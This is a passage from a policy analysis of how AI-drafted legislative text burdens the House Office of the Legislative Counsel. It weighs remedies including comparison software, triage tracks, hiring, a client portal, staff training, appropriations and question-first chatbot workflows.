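AI-drafted text could cause a different problem. The builders based the software's vocabulary on bills that had advanced past introduction, because their drafting is more standardised. If a chatbot writes that section 12(b) "is modified to replace 2026 with 2031", the draft lacks the phrase the software looks for. The 2023 version might have shown no change and no error, and a staffer could have taken the lack of warnings as a good sign.

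A freestanding bill, such as one that creates a new grant programme and defines "State" as the 50 states, contains no amendment for the Suite to check.

### Who can use the Suite

All House staff can view bills and compare two versions of a bill. To upload a draft and compare it with current law, they need the advanced edition, which requires an online course they can take at any time. According to the House Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), the whole drafting office has advanced access, as do about 100 people in a Senate pilot that began in 2025.

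The House could ask every staffer who sends the office ready-made amendments to take the course and run the draft through the Suite first. This would cost very little and would probably catch many misquotations, though some staff would need help interpreting the errors.

The patients' charity can't use the Suite because it is on an internal House site. The American Governance Institute's *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills* includes a proposal to make the Suite public. The charity could then find out, before any congressional office saw its bill, that the bill misquotes the Social Security Act. The risk is that the charity might present a clean printout as proof that the bill was sound.

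### Whether the office's attorneys can use AI

Charlotte Lee's complaint that the office's attorneys can't use commercial AI seems to conflict with Burke's testimony that some of its staff were evaluating Microsoft Copilot with the House's authorisation. At a House hearing in December 2025, members heard that licences would be available from January to every House support office, including the drafting office.

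Both accounts could be roughly true. In the quotation that The Next Web reproduces, the words "commercially available" are in square brackets, which normally means a journalist supplied them. Lee may have been talking about everyday drafting, while Burke described a trial by a few people. Lee may also have been unaware of the trial. The office has some access to commercial AI, but there is no public evidence that its attorneys generally use Copilot on clients' bills.

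Copilot could save an attorney time in legal research, the example Burke gave, by finding every provision of Medicare law that mentions a similar test. But a trial limited to research wouldn't show whether it can repair a twelve-page draft. To test that, the attorneys would need to give it real drafts, and they would have to be sure this wouldn't violate their duty of confidentiality.

The office also has to decide how accurate a tool needs to be. Wilson, of the POPVOX Foundation, criticises the attitude of "100 percent accuracy or nothing" that Wilson sees in the Library of Congress's approach to AI. Wilson argues that no AI system can meet this standard, so expensive tools go unused. The argument is persuasive for research, where an attorney will open each statute anyway and a missed result does little harm if the attorney would have missed it too, but much less so for text that nobody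 will check again.

Representative Morelle has said that AI can't replace the office's professionals, but that doesn't mean he opposes giving them AI. FedScoop reported that at the June hearing on the Congressional Research Service, he wanted AI to make its analysts more efficient but "never, ever replace them." He was unsure whether using AI to write legislation quickly was good, but added, "that's the world we're living in."

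### Hiring and a floater team

More attorneys would help with every kind of request, whoever drafted it. Burke planned to hire 11 attorneys in fiscal year 2025, compared with the usual four to six, and six more in 2026. Four of the 11 had worked in the office before, so they could take on requests immediately and train others. Average experience rose from 11.4 years in 2024 to 12.1 in April 2025, perhaps partly because they returned. The office can't rely on rehiring indefinitely, because only so many former attorneys want to come back.

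Burke also hoped to create a "floater team" of two or three attorneys whom the office could reassign every week. If a committee session kept the health finance team busy, the floaters could prepare members' health bills. That should work well for a simple bill. A floater could check the citations in the charity's Medicare draft but might not see that the bill also needs to change section 1862, so a specialist would still have to read it. In April 2025 Burke wanted to fill the most urgent vacancies before starting the team.

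Hiring also adds capacity slowly. A new attorney may need years to master Medicare, while a lobbying firm with a chatbot can start sending twice as many drafts within a week. If Hershowitz is right that the volume will keep growing, the office probably can't hire fast enough to keep up unless it also changes the drafts it receives.

### Triage and the formatting-only track

Burke argues for sorting requests by level of legal review because not every client wants a full review and bills serve "a variety of legitimate goals". For example, a member may introduce a bill to draw attention to a disease without expecting it to pass.

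The formatting-only track makes sense for these clients. Most introduced bills go no further, so spending a specialist's afternoon on each one would be wasteful. The House drafts in structured files, using software that the Office of the Clerk maintains. An attorney's team can put a client's text into this format without studying it as law, and the formatted text is easier for the Clerk and the Government Publishing Office to process.

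But the track also lets AI-drafted text through without a legal review, which may cause harm later. Suppose a staffer chooses formatting only so that the blood test bill can be introduced on Thursday, in time for a patients' conference. Two years later, a committee short of time copies the text into a larger health bill. Because the text looks like the attorneys' own work, the committee's staff may reasonably assume that the office checked it.

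Representative Torres points out that members and their staff are responsible for what they introduce, so they are to blame if the blood test bill is wrong. But a 24-year-old staffer may still lack the knowledge to find the mistake.

The office could reduce the risk without closing the track. It could note in each file that nobody reviewed the text as law, and tell any committee that later asks to use the text. It could also run every formatting-only draft that amends existing law through the Suite and report any errors to the client. That would take some staff time, because a person would have to separate real mistakes from gaps in the database. Burke's testimony doesn't mention either safeguard or give the number of clients who choose the track.

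### The drafting study and a possible portal

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, House appropriators ordered a report on how members' offices and the drafting attorneys could work together more easily. The Clerk and the Legislative Counsel submitted it that October, according to the House Office of the Clerk's *Adopting Standardized Formats for Legislative Documents* (2023). The Clerk's office later asked companies for quotes on a full study. In April 2025 Burke was still waiting for the resulting plan, which might include an online portal for clients.

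A portal could improve on email by requiring clients to enter their policy decisions before they submit a draft. For a grant programme, these might include who qualifies, which agency is in charge and where the money comes from. The form could also have separate boxes for the client's original request to a chatbot and for any wording that has already been negotiated. The attorney could then see, for example, that a hospital association had negotiated paragraph (3) but that nobody had asked for the report to Congress.

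The weakness is that a busy staffer can have a chatbot fill in the form. Staffers are more likely to do this if the form is long, or they may go back to sending an email. A few questions that only the member's office can answer would probably work better than thirty.

### Training and the POPVOX proposal

The office already teaches House staff about legislation. It offers a popular interactive course called Leg Counsel 201, and in 2025 it planned a Leg Counsel 301 on the later stages of drafting. Burke thinks staff need this training more than usual because so many of them are new. But the attorneys' workload limits how much teaching they can do.

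The POPVOX Foundation asked Congress to fund a separate House office for AI training, the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH. It would cost $1 million and start with six staff, who would train members' and committee offices, hold office hours and offer practical advice. Wilson's testimony also requested:

- $650,000 for eight congressional support agencies to try out AI tools, including $50,000 for the drafting office
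- $500,000 to speed up the House's security reviews of new technology, which can take more than a year

The $50,000 seems especially useful because each agency would have to compare at least two products, and the people who do the work, rather than technical staff, would run the trial. For the drafting office, this could mean attorneys testing Copilot and another product on the same set of past bills.

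C-TECH is harder to judge. By the office's 2025 figures, $1 million would pay for about six more of its own employees. Six trainers could reach far more people than six new attorneys could help, and reach them sooner. But training that makes staff more confident with chatbots could lead them to send the office more AI-drafted bills. The benefit to the attorneys would depend on whether C-TECH taught staff to attach current law, read the whole draft and settle the policy first.

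### What the fiscal 2027 spending bill does

The House Appropriations subcommittee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Legislative Branch* (2026), would give the drafting office $19,202,000. Burke had asked for $18.4 million for 2026, roughly 25 percent more than the office was then getting, according to Roll Call. The extra $802,000 over that request would pay for about five employees or a raise of around 4 percent, but not both. The wider account for House officers and employees, which includes the office, would shrink by $6.7 million from its 2026 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

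The draft's House accounts set aside no money for C-TECH, a drafting portal, or the fund for trying out AI tools. By comparison, they give $1.25 million to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, the small House office that POPVOX used as its model. They also include $4 million for House modernisation projects in general, which could pay for a portal or a trial of C-TECH if the Committee on House Administration and the appropriators approved.

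The full Appropriations Committee approved the bill 34–28 on 20 May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) lists 18 amendments from that meeting, none of them about the drafting office. The House had not voted on the bill by 30 July, and Politico's report came out more than two weeks later.

### Sending an idea instead of a bill

The simplest change would be for clients to tell the office in ordinary language what they want. For the blood test, a staffer could write that Medicare should cover it once a year for patients without symptoms, that the member doesn't want an age limit, and that the payment rate is open to discussion. The attorney could start drafting from that description, which anyone in the member's office could check.

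This fits Ballou's view that AI can help lawmakers process information but can't replace the art of drafting. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz thank him for his leadership on the Suite, so he isn't hostile to software. On his view, a staffer might use Claude to summarise the evidence on the blood test and compare how private insurers cover it, then leave the bill's text to the office.

The House can't easily make this a rule. The office's 1970 charter allows members to ask for help with other people's drafts, and a charity that has spent months negotiating a paragraph will want the attorney to see it. A chatbot might also invent a decision in a one-page explanation, but the staffer is more likely to notice it there than on page nine of a bill.

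Requiring clients to label AI-drafted text would probably help less on its own, because the attorney couldn't learn from the label what the member wants.

### Giving staff tools tied to current law

A better chatbot could prevent many of the mistakes in the drafts that clients send. The most useful version would draw on the statute compilations that the office maintains, check quotations against them, and cite only provisions it could find there. The Clerk's office is already moving these compilations and the positive-law titles of the Code into its systems for the Suite. A drafting tool could use the same data, although any gaps in the data would affect the tool too.

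The House is moving in this direction, but not specifically for drafting. In July 2026 the House's modernisation subcommittee announced a programme to help staff build their own applications and a request for money to develop "My Intelligent Assistant", an AI agent connected to House data, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Legislative Data Update* (2026). The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* praises an existing tool from Representative Keith Self's office that summarises bills, suggests floor strategies and drafts regulatory impact statements for less than a dollar per analysis.

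A drafting tool with access to current law would mostly fix citations and quotations. It would still need to prompt the member to specify whether to include tribal governments. By making drafting easier, it might also add to the volume of drafts that worries Hershowitz. The office would benefit only if the total time saved on drafts exceeded the time spent on the extra ones.

### Having the chatbot ask the questions

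TaxProf Blog suggests that the trouble with using AI to draft tax bills lies in the workflow. A chatbot will probably do badly as the only step between an idea and a bill, but it might help if people used it repeatedly while they worked out the policy.

For the firefighters' gear, a staffer could tell the chatbot to write only questions, not bill text. One might be whether volunteers who owe no income tax should benefit. The staffer takes this to the member, who says yes. That rules out a deduction or a nonrefundable credit, so the attorney gets a request with the most important decision already made. Later, in a drafting session, the attorney and the staffer could have the chatbot produce several definitions of "volunteer" and look for people each one would leave out.

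This is the most promising proposal, because it deals with missing decisions as well as wrong citations, and a staffer can try it today with an ordinary chatbot. But while Hussey could refuse to write anything until he was satisfied, a chatbot will usually write the bill as soon as the staffer types "you decide", and the chatbot is then making the member's policy choices again.

A chatbot may also ask ten sensible questions and miss the one a specialist would ask first. The office's subject teams could write short lists of questions for common kinds of bill, which staff could paste into any chatbot or answer themselves. A list for Medicare would start with whether the patients have symptoms, since that determines whether the bill has to change section 1862. The health finance team could write that list in an afternoon, though it may be too busy to do so.
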